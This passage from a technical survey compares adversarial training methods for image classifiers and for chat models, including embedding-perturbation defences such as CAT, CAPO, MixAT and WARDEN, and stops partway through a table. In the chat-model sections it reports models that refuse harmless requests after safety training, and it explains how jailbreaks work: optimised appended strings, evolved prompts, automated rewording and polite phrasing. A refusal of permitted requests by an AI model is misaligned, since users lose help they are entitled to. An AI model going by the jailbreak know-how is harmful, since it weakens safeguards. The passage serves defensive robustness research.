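They don't prevent the collapse at every depth. The next table shows which layers Park and Lee perturbed on CIFAR-10 in addition to the input.

| Perturbed besides the input | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
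|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain FGSM) | 87.42% | 0.00% |
| conv1 and conv2 (SLAT) | 85.91% | 44.62% |
| conv3 and conv4 | 84.60% | 0.00% |
| All four groups | 81.41% | 43.58% |

SLAT's definition allows any set of layers, but every run in the paper perturbs the input, so the experiments don't show whether perturbing only the hidden layers would protect against altered pixels. Leaving the input out would save little time, because conv1 is a single convolution in the usual naming of this network and almost all the computation comes after it.

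Adding hidden perturbations to FGSM training with a random start also raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, from 3.90% to 44.95%. That is still below SLAT's 47.06%, perhaps because the method computed the hidden perturbations for the clean image rather than the randomly shifted one.

SLAT uses a radius of 8/255 at all three places, a value taken from the pixel scale. Park and Lee tried values from 0.6 to 1.0 times that radius and kept the largest because it gave high robust accuracy. They didn't test larger values. Features have no fixed scale, so another network may need a quite different radius.

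### An adapter for a trained network

In *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) insert a small network, called an adapter, into a trained network, the backbone. Of their two versions, the one that needs less computation trains only the adapter. In their main experiments, PGD perturbs the backbone's features at layer 3, and the adapter receives the result at layer 4. Each PGD step is 3.5% of the features' mean absolute value in the batch, so ten steps can change a feature by up to 35% of that mean.

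During training, the adapter contains two small variational autoencoders, which compress the features and rebuild them. One learns to extract the robust part of the features, which should still indicate the correct class after an attack. The other learns to extract the non-robust part, which indicates the wrong class after an attack. Two copies of the backbone's upper layers classify these parts. The first copy is trained to give the correct label for both clean and perturbed features. The second is trained to give the correct label for clean features and, for perturbed ones, the wrong label the backbone gave. Another loss term pulls the robust parts of the clean and perturbed features together and pushes them away from the non-robust parts.

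After training, the developer keeps only the autoencoder for the robust part. For DeiT-B, an image transformer with 86 million weights, the adapter adds about 8% to the computation for each image.

Wu and colleagues found that training was faster when they perturbed deeper layers. With a frozen Wide ResNet-28-10 backbone, a batch of 100 images took 1.187 seconds when they perturbed the pixels, 1.184 for the first layer, 0.745 for the second and 0.444 for the third, which is 63% less than for the pixels. PGD training of the entire network took 1.862 seconds per batch. The adapter was also about 20% faster than a single-step FGSM method.

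The protection depends heavily on the backbone and on what the attacker knows. The results below are for white-box attacks, where the attacker knows both the backbone and the adapter. "Diffusion-data training" is adversarial training with extra images from a generative model.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |
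| with adapter | 93.8% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| PGD-trained backbone | 85.7% | 56.0% | 48.4% |
| with adapter | 84.1% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Backbone from diffusion-data training | 92.9% | 74.7% | 67.9% |
| with adapter | 92.1% | 73.7% | 72.2% |

On an ordinary backbone, the adapter gives almost no protection. Because the encoder is frozen, altered pixels may move the features further than the perturbations used to train the adapter did. On robust backbones, the adapter raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 3 to 4 points but slightly lowered it under PGD. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with accuracy under attack at 4.7% on an ordinary backbone and rising from 37.9% to 42.1% on the strongest one.

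Wu and colleagues focus mainly on grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the public backbone but not the adapter. They test this by computing altered images on the backbone alone, then feeding them to the complete model. With an ordinary backbone, the model with the adapter kept 92.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy falls to 2.5% when the attacker also knows the adapter, so nearly all the protection comes from keeping the adapter secret. Wu and colleagues suggest encrypting it.

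In the grey-box test, an adapter trained on perturbed pixels scored higher under PGD (97.9%) than on clean images (94.3%), although an attack should make images harder to classify. PGD uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the adapter has probably learned to recognise traces of that label in the perturbation.

The adapter's gain under the Carlini and Wagner attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attack's search apparently had trouble with the adapter. This attack minimises the size of the perturbation and the classifier's margin together, instead of working within a fixed radius. Under it, the adapter raised the accuracy of the PGD-trained backbone from 7.5% to 53.8%, by far the largest gain in the white-box tests. But the $\ell_2$ version of AutoAttack reduced the same backbone with the adapter to 27.1%. An ordinary backbone with the adapter kept 22.9% under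 Carlini and Wagner but only 2.9% under AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, DeiT-B with an adapter scored 70.8% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255, one percentage point more than an adversarially trained model with three times as many weights. Wu and colleagues place this comparison among their grey-box results but don't state whether the attacker knew the adapter, and the comparison isn't fair if the attacker didn't.

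### Turning perturbed features back into images

*LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022), short for latent boundary-guided adversarial training, also starts from hidden features, but it trains the classifier on images. It takes the features that enter the last layer of a trained network, weights them by importance with a small attention layer, and fits a linear boundary between two classes with a support vector machine. It then moves each example's features perpendicular to that boundary, which is the shortest way across. A trained generator decodes the moved features into images, and the classifier trains on them.

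Using the boundary avoids the search for a perturbation, since one direction works for many examples and needs no repeated gradient steps. But decoding requires the developer to train a generator first and run it once for every new example, and the classifier has to start from an image again, as with perturbed latent codes. Because the features come from a network that has finished training, a developer could generate the images once and reuse them, but the images would then no longer adapt to the classifier's weaknesses as it trains.

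Decoding perturbed features into an image lets a person check that the image still deserves its label, which hidden perturbations don't allow. Zhou and colleagues also expect images near the decision boundary to distort the classifier less than pixel perturbations do. They report that their method, LADDER, balances clean and robust accuracy better than competing methods on CIFAR-10 and three other image sets. However, they designed it for black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows neither the network's structure nor its weights. Success against such an attacker is weaker evidence of robustness than a white-box AutoAttack result.

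### Cost at equal robust accuracy

A fair comparison of training time would train each method to the same accuracy under the same strong attack. SLAT and the adapter come closest, but neither reaches the robust accuracy of PGD from scratch in less time. SLAT falls four points short on CIFAR-10. The adapter beats a PGD-trained network by three points, but it needs a network that has already been through PGD training. The additional training time is modest, since the adapter converges in about 25 epochs, which take roughly an hour and a half on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at 0.444 seconds per batch.

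Park and Lee also leave out PGD with two or three steps. Their timings for FGSM and PGD-7 suggest that two steps would take about 147 minutes and three about 194, compared with 104.6 for SLAT. If either version scored close to 44.62% under AutoAttack, SLAT's advantage over taking fewer steps would be much smaller.

Input-space methods have improved since 2021. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method LIET came much closer to its PGD baseline than SLAT did to PGD-7 in the SLAT paper. The scores themselves aren't comparable because the networks and schedules differ.

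Whether hidden perturbations are needed also depends on the attack radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested plain FGSM training on the same architecture as SLAT. Plain FGSM training gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 10/255. It may therefore be enough for a developer who needs protection only against very small changes.

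The same paper shows that the choice of attack can reverse a ranking. Its own single-step input-space method scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 47.06% for SLAT under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Under AutoAttack, SLAT scored higher, at 44.62% compared with 42.43%, though the two methods had different training schedules, so this two-point difference may not be meaningful.

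### Methods that aim at clean accuracy

For clean accuracy, there is better evidence that perturbing features saves computation. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition*, propose a method called A-FAN. It perturbs features in the last block of a network by a small amount and scales the perturbation to several strengths, which takes almost no extra work when the attack has a single step. It then transfers only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the perturbed features to the clean ones:

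$$h_{\text{mix}} = \sigma_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{h_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}} + \mu_{\text{adv}}.$$

The network trains on the clean features and these mixtures. For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran AdvProp, a method by Xie and colleagues that trains on clean and adversarial images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Seconds per epoch | ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | Seconds per epoch |
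|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.30% | 23 | 77.00% | 2,628 |
| AdvProp (pixels) | 94.52% | 123 | 77.60% | 13,352 |
| A-FAN (features) | 94.67% | 56 | 77.50% | 6,237 |

A-FAN and AdvProp gave similar accuracy, but A-FAN took less than half as long. Part of the saving may come from fewer attack steps. On ImageNet, A-FAN used one step, and AdvProp probably used several, because it took five times as long as ordinary training. With a single step on the pixels, training on clean and adversarial images should take only about three times as long.

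The gains in accuracy are small but occur on several tasks. A-FAN raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.21% to 76.33% when both versions trained on 90% of the data, and from 75.98% to 76.63% with all of it. The standard object detection score on Pascal VOC 2007 rose from 73.96% to 75.38%. Random noise of similar strength lowered it slightly, to 73.91%, so the direction of the perturbation matters. Strengthening the attack reversed the gain for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where one step raised accuracy by 0.87 points but five steps lowered it by 1.96.

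Of the methods here meant to improve accuracy, only A-FAN was tested for robustness, and it did poorly. Against a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 scored 0.00% with ordinary training, 4.86% with A-FAN and 50.72% with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues state that robustness wasn't their aim. PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so even 4.86% may overstate A-FAN's robustness.

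Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA), which Li proposed in May 2026, computes one perturbation per class instead of one per image. For each class, it uses three PGD steps to find a perturbation that raises the loss, as in adversarial training, if the class has below-average accuracy, or lowers the loss otherwise. On CIFAR-100, LPA cut the error of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 18.85% to 16.48%, compared with 17.08% for a similar method that perturbs only the output scores. Training a ResNet-110 with LPA took about 18% longer than usual.

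Li reports no tests against adversarial attacks. The comparison also omits ordinary adversarial perturbations of the features, computed separately for each image, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from perturbing whole classes and lowering the loss for some of them.

Li explains the method with two conjectures about the length of the feature vector. Perturbations that lengthen it should act like additional varied data for a class, and perturbations that shorten it should make the class more compact. The first conjecture assumes that a perturbation can both raise the loss and lengthen the vector, which isn't always possible. Suppose a linear head's score for a class increases with the first feature, and an example of that class has the features $(3, 0)$. Within a radius of 1, the perturbation that raises the loss most gives $(2, 0)$, which is shorter. The improved error rates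 don't directly test either conjecture.

Some feature perturbations are meant to improve accuracy on kinds of images missing from the training set. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, trained a small object detector on ordinary photographs and tested it on clip art, watercolours and a different photograph collection. They also trained it on power-line inspection images taken in clear weather and tested it on rain, fog and snow. Most of the nine perturbation methods they compared mix or randomise feature statistics without searching for a higher loss, so they are not adversarial.

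The study's own method, which randomly shifts the phases of the wave patterns that make up a feature map, had the highest average score in both settings. It raised the detection score from 6.20% to 9.00% for the new styles and from 47.07% to 48.70% for bad weather. All nine methods helped with the new styles, but seven did worse than no perturbation in bad weather. The study measures only detection accuracy and includes no adversarial attacks, so it gives no evidence of robustness to them.

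Benelmostafa and Baroud also measured how far each method moves the features, how much it changes the relations between channels, how the movement divides between objects and background, and how much of the movement falls outside the main directions of the clean features. The better methods tended to have similar values. They offer this "favorable region" only as a hypothesis, because they studied one detector and two groups of datasets and identified the region from the test results. Stronger perturbation wasn't generally better. In one series of runs with their method, the distance the features moved more than tripled, while the average score on new styles fell by almost a quarter.

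### Early or late layers

The best layer to perturb seems to depend on whether the aim is robustness or clean accuracy. SLAT lost all its robustness when it added hidden perturbations only to the two late groups. Park and Lee conjecture that a network needs to be linear mainly in the parts that begin at early layers, since those parts contain all the later ones. A-FAN gave the best clean accuracy when it perturbed the last block, and perturbing several blocks reduced that accuracy.

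Li conjectures that perturbing a well-chosen layer combines the effects of changing the image and changing the output scores. In tests with a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, perturbing the output of the third stage gave the lowest error, which Li takes as confirmation. But a best layer somewhere in the network would also follow from other explanations, and it is unclear where this layer is. Li describes it as middle to late, with two more stages after it, but a standard ResNet-110 for CIFAR has only three stages, so the third stage's output would come just before the final pooling and classifier.

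Wu and colleagues argue mathematically that perturbing an earlier layer raises the loss more when the radius is the same fraction of the features' size. But their proof shows only that the two effects they compare have the same upper limit, so it doesn't establish which is larger. In their grey-box tests at equal relative radii, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 92.9% for the first layer to 67.5% for the second and 37.8% for the third. Yet in their main grey-box experiment, which used a radius chosen for the third layer, perturbing that layer gave 92.8%. Most of the apparent effect of depth may therefore come from using a radius that suited the first layer but was too small for the third.

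## Can perturbing word embeddings protect a language model against altered text?

Training on perturbed word embeddings makes language models harder to attack through text and takes far less computation than training on altered texts. The protection is incomplete, especially against requests that an attacker has reworded.

A language model receives text as a list of word pieces, each numbered by its position in a fixed vocabulary. Pieces 4,012 and 4,013 may be unrelated, so a small change in the number doesn't correspond to a small change in the text. The embeddings are therefore the first quantities in the network that a gradient step can change gradually.

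A perturbed embedding still rarely matches a real word piece. Two perpendicular embeddings of the same length are 1.41 times that length apart, while the main method below moves each embedding by 5% to 30% of the average length. The ball of perturbations around one piece then doesn't contain the other, so the covering condition fails even for a single substitution. It also fails for an attack that appends words, because the ball contains only sequences of the original length. Any protection therefore has to extend beyond the perturbations used in training, and only tests on real text can show whether it does.

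### From better accuracy to defence

Embedding perturbations began as a way to improve accuracy. In 2016, Takeru Miyato and colleagues used them to train text classifiers. They first normalised the vector $v_k$ of each word, using a mean and variance weighted by how often the words occur:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

Normalising the embeddings stops the model from making the perturbation insignificant by learning larger ones. Miyato and colleagues proposed the method only as a regulariser, because an attacker can't access the embedding layer.

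Two methods from 2020 perturb the word embeddings when training BERT and similar pretrained models. FreeLB, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, takes several gradient steps on the embeddings and combines the weight gradients from all of them into one update. SMART, by Jiang, He and colleagues, penalises the model if a small change to the embeddings alters its output. Both were designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary language tasks.

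In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tried perturbing word embeddings to defend chat models against jailbreaks. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and in a jailbreak an attacker alters the text of a request until the model complies.

### CAT and CAPO

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $\hat y$ the harmful answer an attacker wants and $y$ a safe answer, which in this training is always a short apology and refusal. For a request of $n$ word pieces, the permitted perturbations are

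$$\{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n) : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The radius $\epsilon$ applies to each piece separately, so the change to the whole request can be larger than $\epsilon$. With 16 pieces, its length can reach $\sqrt{16}\,\epsilon = 4\epsilon$.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the perturbation radius relative to the average size of a model's embeddings. In the text, they report 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, 0.075 for Zephyr-7B, and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini. Their list of settings instead gives 0.3 for Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini under one of the methods.

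The search takes ten steps of the form

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $f(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability the model gives to the harmful answer. An image attack can succeed with any wrong label, but here the search aims for one particular answer.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) then updates the model with three loss terms:

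$$-\tfrac12 \log f(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12 \log f(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the safe answer more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, with questions $x_u$ and answers $y_u$, because a model trained only on the first two may learn to refuse everything. Ordinary examples outnumber harmful ones seven to one.

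The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In early experiments it tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off each of the first two terms once it falls below a cut-off. For most models, the cut-off for the second term is a log-probability of −5. (The formula they print has the two cases reversed, but their description makes the intention clear.)

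Their other method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training, $f_\theta$, with a fixed copy of the original model, $f_{\theta_0}$:

$$\Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is smallest at $h = 2$. Training therefore pushes the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's, measured under attack, toward $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value in the original model without an attack. Exceeding this target raises the loss, so training does not keep strengthening the model's refusals.

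The target is relative to the original model, so meeting it doesn't ensure a safe answer. If the original model assigned the harmful answer 100 times the probability of the safe one, a model that exactly met the target would still assign it about 14 times the probability.

### The cost compared with R2D2

Mazeika and colleagues, who developed R2D2, already limit its search for GCG texts to five rounds per update, but each round still runs 513 forward passes. The table counts forward and backward passes separately.

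| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-passes to attack one example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks during training | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Half-passes for the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Attacking one example thus takes 128.5 times less computation with embedding perturbations. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole training takes 299 times less computation with CAPO than with R2D2. The same counts give a 708-fold saving for CAT over R2D2.

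The savings for whole runs are larger partly because R2D2 attacks more examples, so the figure of 128.5 is a better measure of the benefit of searching through vectors instead of words. The measured times support this figure for CAT. An R2D2 update took 490 times as long as a CAT update but attacked four times as many examples, so it took about 122 times as long per attack.

The gap is smaller for versions of R2D2 that reuse the texts they find, as in the operation counts by He and colleagues.

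Ten gradient steps still make training much slower than ordinary fine-tuning. Xhonneux and colleagues tried CAPO with one step on Gemma-2B, which would cut the total number of half-passes to a quarter. One-step training lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps, but it lowered the score on a knowledge test by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. Training didn't use GCG, so this result is some evidence against catastrophic overfitting, though only from one small model and one attack.

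### Results on altered text

Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models against GCG's appended strings and two other attacks. AutoDAN evolves a more natural-looking prompt, and PAIR has another language model reword the request repeatedly. The first three results columns give the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. The fourth gives the share of harmless requests the model answered. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

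| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4 |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3 |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9 |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3 |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 54.3 |
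| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 43.2 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 43.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 60.3 |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 56.7 |
| with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7 |

(The paper's table labels the embedding-trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and the training settings indicate CAT. For PAIR against R2D2, the text gives 40% instead of 60%.)

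CAT and CAPO greatly reduced the success of appended strings on all five models, although neither method trains on such strings. Rewording attacks such as PAIR were harder to resist. PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral-7B trained with CAT, and CAT made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini.

These percentages come from 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. The difference between CAT and CAPO on Gemma-2B under PAIR is one request. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as 7%.

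A control experiment shows that the perturbations matter. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini with the CAPO loss but without perturbing the embeddings, and GCG's success rate barely changed. The attack succeeded on one fewer request out of 40 against Gemma-2B and one more against Phi-3-mini.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO. An embedding attack with no size limit broke every model they trained. This is evidence that the robustness doesn't come from misleading gradients, but it also shows that the models resist only limited changes to their embeddings.

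**Usefulness.** A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, and standard tests may miss this. MMLU usually omits the chat template, the markers that indicate a conversation, so a model that refuses only in conversations can keep its score. With the template, the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, the one trained with CAT refused 217, and the original refused none. The two trained models differ much less here than on the harmless requests in the table.

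The wording of the training data explains some of the refusals. Most harmful requests in the training set are commands, and the R2D2 model learned to refuse commands. It refused to tell a story when commanded to, but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to comply with some harmful requests. Attacks using politely worded requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2 and 0% against Zephyr trained with CAT, but their success rate against Gemma-2B rose from 5% to 10% after training with CAPO.

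### Why might embedding perturbations help against text?

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a setting simple enough for a proof. In-context learning means that a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Here, the prompt contains $N$ input-output pairs, $(x_i, y_i)$, followed by a new input $x_q$. All outputs in a prompt follow the same linear rule, $y = w \cdot x$, but $w$ differs from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer the rule from the pairs and predict the output for $x_q$.

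The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer. It first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix $W$. Training moves each of the $N$ embedded inputs by up to $\epsilon$. The test attack moves the last $M$ inputs before embedding, by up to $\rho$, to represent an attack that adds text to the end of a prompt.

The result depends on the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $W$, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. Up to constant factors, the error under attack is at most

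$$\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{a constant},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. For a given embedding matrix, a larger training radius lowers the bound. Very large singular values raise the numerator, and a very small one lowers the denominator, so the bound favours a matrix whose singular values are neither.

The bound concerns altered inputs although training perturbs only embeddings, which makes it relevant to the question. However, a lower limit on the error doesn't mean that the model has become more useful. Suppose that inputs are single numbers with variance 1, that $W = 1$, and that the prompt contains many pairs. The formula for the trained model then gives

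$$\text{prediction} = \frac{\text{correct answer}}{1+\epsilon^2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 3$, the first term of the bound is 82 times smaller than without training perturbations, but the model predicts only a tenth of the correct answer. This loss of accuracy is easy to overlook because it is contained in the bound's constant. As the radius grows further, the prediction approaches zero for every prompt. No attack can mislead such a model, just as none can mislead a chat model that refuses everything.

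Because of the fourth powers, the theory also predicts a visible benefit only if the smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is about as small as the radius. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 1, the radius of 0.05 that Fu and Wang use in their experiments changes the denominator only from 1 to 1.000006. Training can also change $W$, so it could offset a larger radius by scaling up the embeddings.

The simplification leaves out most of a language model's complexity, including its many layers, the nonlinear steps between them and the harmful answers. Its inputs are continuous, so the attack can change them gradually. Fu and Wang argue that the embedding step is realistic, because looking up a word's vector is the same as multiplying a matrix by a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary. But replacing one word moves the one-hot vector by $\sqrt2$ in a single jump,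 and a real suffix adds new positions to the text instead of changing existing ones. Another limitation is that the model in the proof minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, not the loss itself.

Evidence from real models on the radius is unclear. Xhonneux and colleagues write that larger radii made Gemma-2B more robust and less useful, but in their appendix, raising the radius from 0.0125 to 0.1 cut the loss under GCG from 14.9 to almost zero, which means the attack became easier.

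**The regularised method.** The theory led Fu and Wang to add a penalty to CAT that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix towards their mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2.$$

They tested this method, ER-CAT, on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks, four that use optimised strings and two that rewrite the request. The table shows the average success rate across the six attacks. Usefulness is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of an older reference model, corrected for length.

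| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
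| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT lowered the average success rate on all six models, but it harmed answer quality much more than the MMLU scores above indicate. On Mistral-7B, usefulness fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

ER-CAT wasn't consistently better than CAT. It left Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B more useful than CAT did, but slightly easier to attack. The reverse was true for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the other two models were both less useful and easier to attack. Training with ER-CAT took 9% to 36% longer.

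The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty either. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT, and the lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. They didn't report a run that used the 0.1 weight without the penalty. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no clear effect.

### Adding some real text

If rewording is the main gap, one remedy is to include reworded requests in training. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, take this approach. They use a language model to paraphrase harmful requests in persuasive ways, then perturb the embeddings of the paraphrase. With $R(x)$ for the set of paraphrases of $x$, the permitted examples are

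$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\}.$$

The paraphrase makes a large jump to another real text, and the gradient steps explore the area around it. Some batches start from the plain request instead. A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests, so it never combines the two changes.

Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it, much as AutoAttack does for images. They use seven kinds of test, including the plain request. The table's last column gives the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. All rows are for Zephyr-7B.

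| Training | GCG | PAIR | At least one attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10% | 15% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG texts | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Paraphrases alone gave little protection against optimised strings, and embedding perturbations alone gave limited protection against rewording. Combining the two removed most of both weaknesses. MixAT answered more of the XSTest requests than CAT, but still refused about a quarter of them.

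MixAT takes about as long to run as CAT because the paraphrases are quick to generate. Adding texts found by GCG made training take eight times as much compute and cut the number of broken requests from six to three out of 40. Dékány and colleagues considered this improvement too small to justify the extra compute.

Llama-3-8B still refuses too often after MixAT training. It answered only 40.0% of the XSTest requests, compared with 48.4% after CAT and 98.0% before training. But MixAT reduced the success rate of PAIR attacks on that model from 67.5% to 2.5%, whereas CAT did not reduce it (70%).

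The two papers rank CAT and R2D2 in opposite orders under PAIR. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded more often against R2D2 than against CAT, while Dékány and colleagues measured success rates of 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's success rate depends on which model rewords the requests and how many attempts are allowed, so it isn't comparable between papers. The number of requests for which at least one attack succeeds depends less on these choices, and the two defences are close by that measure.

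### More weight on the hardest examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the adversarial loss over a batch, so a few requests that the model handles badly can disappear among many that it handles well. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give the harder requests more weight. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the search for perturbations unchanged and replaces the equal weights in a batch with

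$$q_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/t)},$$

where $L_i$ is the adversarial loss of example $i$. A small $t$ concentrates the weight on the highest losses, and a large $t$ keeps the weights nearly equal. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure of the difference between two distributions, determines how far the weights may move from equality. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3 and a limit of 0.1, the value the experiments use most often, the weights become 28% and 72%.

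WARDEN can learn $t$ along with the model or solve for the best value in every batch. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, solving for it in every batch reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1% without reweighting to 20.6%. Holding the underlying parameter fixed raised the rate to 53.6%, so the improvement depends on adjusting the weights during training.

The improvements were smaller when the starting point was stronger. With CAT on the same model, the average fell from 10.0% to 5.6%. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN reduced the average for MixAT from 1.25% to zero, but this compares a newly trained model with a published one, and the difference is very few requests.

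Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, solving for $t$ cut the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Llama-3-8B with CAT, learning $t$ stopped every attack in the test but lowered that share from 100% to 65%.

The reweighting adds only a small calculation on one number per example, so it should need about as much compute as the method underneath. Zhang and colleagues describe the compute as comparable but report no training times. They test against plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG, but not against PAIR and the other automated rewriting attacks, against which CAT did worst in the MixAT experiments. WARDEN can only emphasise weaknesses that the perturbations expose, so it offers no assurance against a very different attack.

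### A low-rank correction and a reduced copy

The other 2026 method, by He and colleagues, saves computation but loses some robustness. It combines the reduced copy of the model, used to search for perturbations, with a small trainable correction to the features at one layer. It perturbs a hidden layer instead of the embeddings, and they tested it only on classifiers.

The correction has low rank, which means that it can change the features only along a few directions. With $h$ for the features of a word piece and $R$ for a matrix whose 64 rows pick out those directions, it computes

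$$h + R^{\top}(Ah + b - Rh).$$

This replaces the part of $h$ along the 64 directions with a learned linear function, $Ah + b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training updates only $R$, $A$ and $b$, which together have on average 0.0118% as many weights as the model.

The table shows how often GCG changed the label a classifier gave a film review. The number in brackets is the training computation per example, in trillions of operations.

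| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 58% (3,750) | 35% (331) | 19% (162) |
| CAT | 8% (185) | 35% (76) | 19% (32) |
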